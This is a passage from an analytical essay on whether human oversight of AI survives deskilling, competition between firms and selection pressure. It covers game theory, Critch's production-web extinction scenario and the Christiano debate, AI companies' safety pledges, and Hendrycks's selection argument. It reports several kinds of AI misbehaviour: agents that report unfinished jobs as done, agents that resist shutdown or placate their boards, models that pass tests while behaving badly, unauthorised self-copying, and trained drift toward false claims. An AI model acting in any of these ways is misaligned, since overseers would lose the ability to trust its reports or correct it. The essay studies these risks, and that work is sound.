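The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent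 of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

The drop was large, but the doctors' skill was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took so many people from their waiting lists that they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they started using it. The software usually raises detection in randomised trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

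A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of patients before and 30.0 percent after. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

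Even a temporary loss of skill would matter for oversight, because reviewers have to catch the machine's mistakes while using it every day. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that deskilling had no established solution. Hospitals could at least test their doctors regularly without the software.

### Many hands

Skilled and attentive people may still fail to control an outcome if each decides only part of it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Sánchez gives an example from American health care, where a commercial algorithm picked patients for extra help. Its designers used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm picked too few Black patients. When researchers replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the proportion of picked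 patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm predicted costs well, as its designers intended. The hospitals bought an accurate product, and their staff offered help to the people on the list. Probably no one at the hospitals or among the designers decided that Black patients should get less care, and a nurse could not have discovered the fault by looking at the names on the list.

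The tracing condition is meant to prevent this, but it can fail when several people each understand part of the system and nobody understands enough of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. She has a duty to check her aircraft, and its designers have a duty to make the check possible. If she did her part and the designers were at fault, responsibility passes back to them. This divides the blame fairly, provided somebody can reconstruct who knew what. Green worries that human oversight instead lets vendors and agencies shift blame to the official who approved the result.

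A law can always name one person as responsible, which may give her a strong reason to demand better information or refuse to sign. But being named gives her no control over parts of the system that she can't inspect or change.

### Twice the code, less reading

Software companies provide the best evidence that people can review less without obvious harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code that a colleague usually reviews before they become part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company attributed about 90 percent of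 pull requests to AI.

Human review declined at the same time. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Yet the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

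Programmers may not have needed to read as much code as they once did. They keep old versions, so they can often undo a bad change quickly, which partly makes up for reading less. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out hidden problems such as code that is hard to maintain. Their measures would also miss a security hole that nobody finds for two years.

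Reviewers were also still examining AI-written changes, which drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get through review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That is strong evidence of human direction but weaker evidence of control, because "steer" could cover both redesigning a change and typing a single correction.

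Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for work like this, as long as companies don't drop the remaining checks to keep up with rivals. Engineers can test code before they release it and restore the previous version if it fails. The benefits official has no such safeguard, so if she approves the wrong recommendation, she may not learn of the mistake until the family appeals, and by then the family may have lost its home.

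## How competition narrows choices

A software company can often undo its mistakes, but it may still check its work less to keep up with its rivals. Its managers make that decision freely and with good information, and the managers of each rival may make the same one. Premise 3, that people's individual decisions add up to control of the whole, has to hold in that situation too.

### A game with two firms

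Suppose two firms sell the same service. AI agents do the work, and employees check it before it reaches the customer. Every year each firm decides whether to keep this human review or drop it. Review is slow, so if only one firm drops it, that firm can cut its prices and take customers from the other. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other, but both pay for more accidents. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with firm A's profit first.

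| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns more by dropping review whatever B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B keeps review, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop review and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers understand the situation and choose freely, and their AI does what they ask, yet both firms reach a result that neither wanted. Neither can undo it alone, because a firm that brought back review while the other did not would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1.

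The game shows that people can make free decisions and still not control the outcome. It doesn't show how often this happens, because that depends on the payoffs. If customers cared so much about review that a firm dropping it alone earned 2.5 instead of 4, neither firm would want to drop it first.

### What breaks the trap

One remedy is to fine firms that drop review. With a fine of f, a firm that drops review earns 4 − f when its rival keeps review and 2 − f when its rival drops it. Keeping review is better in both cases if f is more than 1. Both firms then keep review and earn 3, and neither pays the fine. Each firm should therefore welcome the fine, as long as it also applies to the other. The fine has to be larger if offenders can hide, and more than 4 if the regulator catches only one in four.

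The firms may also manage without a regulator if they meet again and again. Suppose each firm keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops review for good. Game theorists call this unforgiving strategy a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. A firm that always keeps review gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A firm that drops review now gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth

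4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping review is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A firm that cheats gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. If it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before, the later losses add up to at least as much as the gain.

The weight δ must also account for the chance that there is no next round. A firm might value next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's but see only an even chance that the rivalry will last that long. Its δ is then 0.45, so the firm drops review. This is a particular problem with AI, because a company that expects the first very powerful system to settle the race has little reason to fear what its rivals will do afterwards.

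Firms also have to notice when a rival cheats. If it takes them two rounds instead of one, the cheater gains 1 + δ before the punishment starts, and δ has to be at least √0.5, or about 0.71, for cooperation to last. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's employees still read its agents' work, so inspectors could make cooperation easier even if they had no power to fine anyone.

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to drop review, both will drop it in every round, however patient they are. The grim trigger is also dangerous in practice, because one false suspicion ends the cooperation forever.

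### Rivals who decline an advantage

Firms that keep losing such contests eventually shrink or close. Allan Dafoe applied a similar argument to whole societies to explain why technologies converge in the long run, and called his theory military-economic adaptationism. According to this theory, people may choose freely which technologies to adopt and how to organise themselves around them. But a society that declines a large economic or military advantage loses ground to societies that accept it, and must then copy them or risk becoming poor, weak or conquered. Where competition is weak, the tastes of particular groups can matter more, as the racing cyclists' did.

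Leaders often describe this pressure openly. Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Fear of foreign rivals helps explain why the Soviet government industrialised so fast, but it doesn't explain the forced labour, which was the government's own choice.

If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using records of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how unevenly power was spread among states from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. They treated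 periods when power was spread evenly as more competitive, and found that these periods did have more wars and military disputes.

Countries adopted technology faster in periods when international power was less concentrated. At the average concentration of power, the use of a new technology per person grew by 4.26 percent a year, which doubles it in about 17 years. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, a fairly ordinary difference, use grew by 5.6 percent a year, which doubles it in about 13. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign rival, the relationship became about 20 percent stronger.

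Cause and effect are hard to separate here because technology also makes states powerful. Milner and Solstad found that changes in the concentration of power helped predict later changes in technology adoption, but not the reverse. They warn that such tests establish only which change came first. The result also held when they removed steel and energy, the most technological components, from their measure of power.

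Competition between states predicts how fast the world as a whole adopts technology much better than it predicts the choices of any one country. The concentration of power alone accounts for between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in the worldwide pace, depending on the measure. The statistical model for individual countries and technologies explains only about 9 percent of the yearly variation, even though it also includes war, political system and distance from other users. That leaves a lot of room for national politics to affect the path a country takes.

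Sweden's railways show how competitive pressure can work. By 1853, members of the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Opponents warned that trains might spread cholera, and large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position. Private investors had tried and failed to build a network. The Crimean War broke out that October, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Everyone in the debate already knew that trains could carry troops, but the war made railways more urgent. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared them to fortifications. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building railways.

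Swedes directed every step of this, and they had been able to refuse for a generation. Competition increased the disadvantages of refusing until they changed their minds. However, a counterexample to premise 3 needs a result that people reject, and most Swedes were presumably glad to have the trains. A study of how fast countries adopt technology doesn't measure whether people regretted the result.

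### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) described how competition might lead to human extinction without any person or machine intending it. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course no matter who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead at different times. It may even be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one friend away from the restaurant.

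In Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can agree on deals faster than companies run by people. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

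At this stage goods are plentiful and very cheap, so nobody can persuade a court that consumers are suffering. The companies switch from human-run banks to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely placating them. By the time people are certain something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

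Critch then changed the details, but the ending stayed the same. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks survive by automating themselves. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so strict countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch concluded that making one AI system safe, or closing one company, might not help, because another would take its place. He recommended both giving individual systems better aims and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

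A story can't show that its events are likely, even if its author writes several versions with the same ending. Its value depends on whether each step makes sense for the people taking it. The least convincing step is perhaps the boards' loss of control, since directors have strong reasons to watch over the companies they run.

Critch explained this step in the discussion that followed the post. At first a board meets regularly with its automated chief executive, which keeps the company close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to proceed without them. The system may warn that it will make decisions the board likes less, and the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. This is the same game the two firms play, with board meetings in place of human review.

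Critch took part of the idea from *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander described contests in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, until everyone has sacrificed it and no one is ahead. He named the pattern after Moloch, a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrifice their children.

### Would aligned companies starve their owners?

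Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied that the story assumes, without saying so, that the machines are badly aligned. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would hand the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean water. He argued that competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but not why they would stop passing the gains on to shareholders. If oxygen were running out, an aligned chief executive would tell the board and put as much effort into securing oxygen as into building factories.

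Christiano also thought that people would give up very little by caring about more than growth. He imagined a world that saves and invests 99 percent of its income, and one person who saves only 95 percent and spends the rest. He estimated that this person's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller. The person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900, which leaves about 69 percent of the original share. That is a modest loss over such a long period, and keeping humans alive and comfortable might cost much less than 4 percent of a vastly larger income.

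Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small faults can add up. A number such as 0.9999 looks like 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically 0. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to alignment only if every fault is permanent. Owners would expect a well-aligned system to help them find and repair its faults. Christiano said that a system which keeps its board content for now while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment. He saw the boards' situation as exactly the problem alignment researchers were trying to solve.

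Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficient business gains influence too slowly to alarm anyone. That group's culture pulls ahead, and the other copies its methods to keep up. Critch thought that companies and countries would find it easier to bargain over simple aims, such as more production, than over aims that are difficult to state, such as a life worth living, so the simple aims would gradually win.

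Christiano asked why the ruthless group would pull ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest now and spend later. He also didn't see why producers would cooperate across borders better than their governments do. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. Critch replied that two automated companies would charge each other lower prices whenever both gained. That is true, but it is ordinary trade, and it doesn't explain why the owners of either company would end up with nothing.

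Another participant, the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. Such governments have regulated companies and invaded countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. He thought they could agree to stop the race if honest AI advisers warned them of the danger. Critch still put the chance of extinction through such a race between cultures at 10 percent or more this century.

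Shulman's argument gives reason to expect a better outcome than the one Critch describes, but it doesn't support premise 3, because it relies on governments acting together. Christiano's argument does support it, because if caring about human values takes few resources, each owner can keep doing it separately and lose almost nothing.

By the end, both men accepted that alignment and cooperation each matter. They still disagreed about how much of a disadvantage it is to preserve human values in a competitive economy, and about whether researchers would do more good by working on alignment or on bargaining. The size of the disadvantage matters because, if it is small, weak rules can be enough to preserve safety, and so can repeated play between impatient companies. In the game, if dropping review gained a firm only 0.1 instead of 1, whatever its rival did, a fine just above 0.1 would be enough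 to make firms keep review. In repeated play, they would keep it even if they gave the next round only a tenth of the weight of the present one.

The exchange also left open what would happen to people who own no shares. Christiano's aligned companies serve their shareholders, so everyone else would depend on taxes or generosity. Those people could lose most of their influence even if no company ever acted against its owners' interests.

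### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

AI companies have given some evidence of how much they think safety measures hold them back. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

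Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, gives "a collective action problem" as the explanation. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their chance to do safety research. A firm in the game reasons in much the same way when it expects its rival to drop review.

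Anthropic's change to its promise is good evidence that competition influenced the company, but weaker evidence that competition left it no choice. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its announcement also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the strongest security standard it might need was beyond what any company could achieve alone (Anthropic, 2026). A company that wants more freedom also has a motive to blame its competitors.

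Some people had taken the original promise more seriously than Anthropic now does. In a forum discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Such a promise is attractive because it holds even when keeping it becomes expensive. Rivals and customers who saw Anthropic withdraw this promise have less reason to rely on its next one.

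Anthropic replaced the promise with others that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to. These promises resemble the strategy of a firm that keeps review as long as its rival does, and they share its weakness, because Anthropic admits that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing then.

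OpenAI had already made a similar allowance for competition. In April 2025 it wrote in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic's experience supports both Christiano and Critch on the cost of safety. Anthropic reported that it could introduce its current safeguards against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, but doubted that this would remain true for more capable models. Safety may therefore become expensive when the stakes are highest.

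### Racing to the top, and a delay

Competition can also encourage caution. Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top, and he describes one way it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

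This changes the game's payoffs so that a careless firm loses something it wants, such as good engineers. It can work only for practices that recruits or customers know and care about. Amodei also concedes that a company influences its rivals more when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to join the races for both safety and superintelligence. He considers the safety standard Anthropic aims for far too low to justify that.

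The clearest evidence against a strict trap came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No law required the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Amodei as saying that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and related work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened.

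In the two-firm game, a firm that slows down alone should lose money, and investors should sell. Investors who didn't sell may have thought a safer model would be worth more, or that a six-week delay made little difference to a company with a lead. One morning's share price isn't enough to determine which, especially in the same month as the company's stock market debut. The announcement does show that a leading AI company had some room to slow down by itself, which a strict reading of the game would not allow.

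Competition may leave companies little room to choose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that a commercial race to the bottom could make the risks worse and that companies must slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but also that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The leader in a race gains the most from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. The game also predicts favourable responses from rivals, since both firms prefer slowing together (3) to racing (2), so these responses don't show that any company will slow down first.

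Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and has suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Nolan reported that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for now. A company that waited three months while its rivals did not would risk losing its lead, though a short trial is also a sensible way to test any new rule.

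## How selection shapes what machines pursue

AI systems do some things that nobody decided they should do. If some versions of a system spread faster than others, those versions become common, along with whatever behaviors they happen to have. This process is called selection, and it can shape AI systems even when people are only choosing the product they like best.

### Butler's machines

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He didn't expect cruelty, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair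 them and help them reproduce.

Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. A professor there had argued that machines don't have to struggle for survival, because people do it for them. A mill owner who replaces worse looms with better ones prospers, and one who doesn't falls behind, so looms improve although no loom wants anything. The professor answered the objection that machines can't reproduce by themselves by pointing out that red clover can't either, since it needs bumblebees. Another writer in the novel replied with something close to the instrumental view, that machines are only extra limbs kept outside the body. The professor won, and the country got rid of every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

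Butler's looms gain nothing from their success, but their numbers grow, and more people depend on and work for them. Butler didn't explain why selection should favour machines that dominate people. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution aims at ever greater perfection, which biologists no longer believe.

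### Variation, retention and differing success

The American biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differing success:** some kinds spread faster than others.

The conditions for natural selection don't require genes, so they can apply to machines. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses web browsers as an example. Users moved to Google's Chrome, and rivals imitated it. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and switched to a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. Most users only wanted their pages to load, but their combined choices determined what nearly all browsers would be like.

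Suppose that many companies use AI agents, and that 1 percent of the agents belong to a variant that tends to report a job as finished when it is only nearly finished. Managers see more finished jobs, so the number of these agents grows 10 percent faster in each round of purchases than the number of the others. After *n* rounds the variant's share is

1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 99)

The share of agents that exaggerate grows by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first round and is still just under 10 percent after 25 rounds. But it passes half in round 49 and 99 percent in round 97. No manager wants agents that exaggerate, and none ever compares an honest agent with an exaggerating one.

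A small advantage can take a long time to matter. If the variant grew only 1 percent faster, it would need 462 rounds to pass half. The time also depends on how long each round lasts. 49 rounds could take 49 years, or less than one year for software that companies update every week.

Good traits can spread in the same way. If customers noticed which agents were more careful and bought 10 percent more of them, care would spread just as fast. The example also assumes that nobody steps in, but a manager who discovered the habit in round 25 could still remove it fairly easily. To show that selection threatens human control, someone has to argue that harmful traits will usually have the advantage and that people won't remove them in time.

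### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, argues for both claims. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system to spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which lets them have more cubs of their own, but they aren't trying to spread their genes. His argument has these steps:

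- There will be many AI agents, and they will differ, because users will give them different goals and limits.
- New agents will resemble successful older ones, because developers will copy and adapt what works.
- Some agents will spread faster than others, so selection will act on them.
- Selfish agents will often be the ones that spread faster.
- The mechanisms that lead animals and people to help one another will not lead AI agents to help people.
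- Competition will weaken the safety measures that might otherwise override selection.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, and that if they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Few people would dispute the steps about variety, resemblance and spread. To show that selfish agents have an advantage, Hendrycks compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will stay in use longer than one that is easy to switch off. An agent may also spread because it seems useful even when it isn't. Hendrycks warns that because people reward answers they believe to be true, training could produce models that tell users what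 they want to hear.

The argument about helping draws on biology. Animals help others that can repay them, but a far more capable AI might have as little to gain from people as people have from ravens. Animals also help their relatives. Under a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between a person and an AI agent *r* is essentially zero, so no benefit is large enough. Between two copies of the same model *r* is close to 1, and Hendrycks expects kinship, if anything, to lead AI agents to favour one another over people.

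He bases the claim that competition weakens safety on the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself to play and was much stronger, but its makers understood much less about how it chose its moves. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about selfishness, since AlphaZero resisted its owners no more than Deep Blue did.

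Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also broad. He writes that an AI which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, a standard that would also apply to a combine harvester. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, counts an AI as selfish when it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to accept but less alarming, because agents could be selfish in this sense without ever lying or resisting a shutdown.

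### Dogs and cats

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that the outcome depends on who or what does the selecting, which the conditions don't specify. People have decided for thousands of years which dogs may have puppies, and owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding. Dogs meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient.

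Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models have been more like dogs. When OpenAI developed GPT-5, its staff decided what to build and could discard any version they disliked. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself.

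Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power over many generations. But they disagree with him about whether an ordinary market resembles that situation.

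Some argue that competition can make a technology safer, and cite aviation. Passengers prefer airlines that don't crash, regulators set standards, and courts make careless companies pay. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. But plane crashes are widely reported, and the reports name the airline. If a chatbot slightly misleads a million people, most of them may never find out, so their choices will put little pressure on its maker.

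### What breeders can't see

Breeders can control reproduction completely and still not control every trait. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters", which complicates their own argument. Pug breeders chose the parents of every litter and selected for flat faces, and many of their dogs struggle to breathe, which no breeder wanted.

Selection by people can also favour disguise. For centuries rice farmers weeded their fields by hand, and the barnyard grass that looked most like young rice tended to survive. One form of the grass now resembles rice so closely that farmers have trouble telling the seedlings apart. The farmers were intelligent and knew what they wanted, but they could remove only the weeds they recognised.

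Boudry and Friederich argue that the idea that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it seems to presuppose what it is meant to explain, because only an already selfish AI would have a reason to hide. That is a fair reply if the AI is scheming, but barnyard grass escaped farmers' weeding without having any reason to hide. Likewise, a model that happens to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere will pass the tests without intending to deceive anyone. Boudry and Friederich also say that the deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Developers do have one advantage over the farmers, because they can change their tests whenever they like.

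The debate resumed in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. In a letter later that year, *Reply to Boudry*, they argued that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare catastrophes.

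Another objection to the comparison with domestication is that it assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and while its developer may select for obedience, an online platform may later select for whatever holds people's attention. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that domestication doesn't require central control. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners, each with their own tastes, produced many kinds of crops and dogs without a central plan. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over. In his view, if a platform breeds AI to be addictive, the harm comes from human greed, as it did with cigarettes.

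Many breeders can together produce something none of them wanted, even though Boudry is right that the selection of AI systems isn't blind. Variety protects people only if the breeders want different things, and most platforms want the same thing, attention. Breeders control the result when they decide which copies get made and can observe the traits that matter. Even then, the people who live with the result may have wanted something else.

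Nobody has shown that AI systems are evolving in the wild. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They say evolution did not produce these abilities, but that the abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He compares it to computer viruses, which defenders have fought for decades without a catastrophe. But he accepts that imperfect defences would favour the copies best at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements.

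### Selecting for applause

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to a model when an audience selects the outputs it is trained on. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The models wrote competing versions of each message, and 20 people, all simulated by another model, chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

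Another model checked for problems in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training on both winners and comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
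| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although El and Zou report that they had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. In one example, the product description didn't specify what a watch case was made of. The original model didn't mention the material either, but the trained one praised its "soft and flexible silicone". The audience could see that this pitch was more specific but couldn't check it, so in effect they rewarded specific claims whether or not they were true.

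Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The 188.6 percent increase in social media disinformation reported in the paper's summary is a rise in Qwen's rate from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so audiences don't always reward falsehood. After training on the winning sales pitches alone, Qwen made false claims in 1.43 percent of its pitches, up from 0.91 percent, but it beat its earlier version in only 50.08 percent of comparisons. Since the extra false claims barely helped it sell, something other than the audience's preferences may have produced them.

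El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. The simulated audience was therefore a reasonable guide to human taste, at least for sales. The great majority of the trained model's pitches contained no false claims, so this result doesn't mean that people liked the false claims.

### Prices without an agreement

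Unlike El and Zou's models, which learned from people's choices, pricing programs can learn from each other's. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each choice will earn. The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, meaning the price that would result if each seller did the best it could against the others in a single round.

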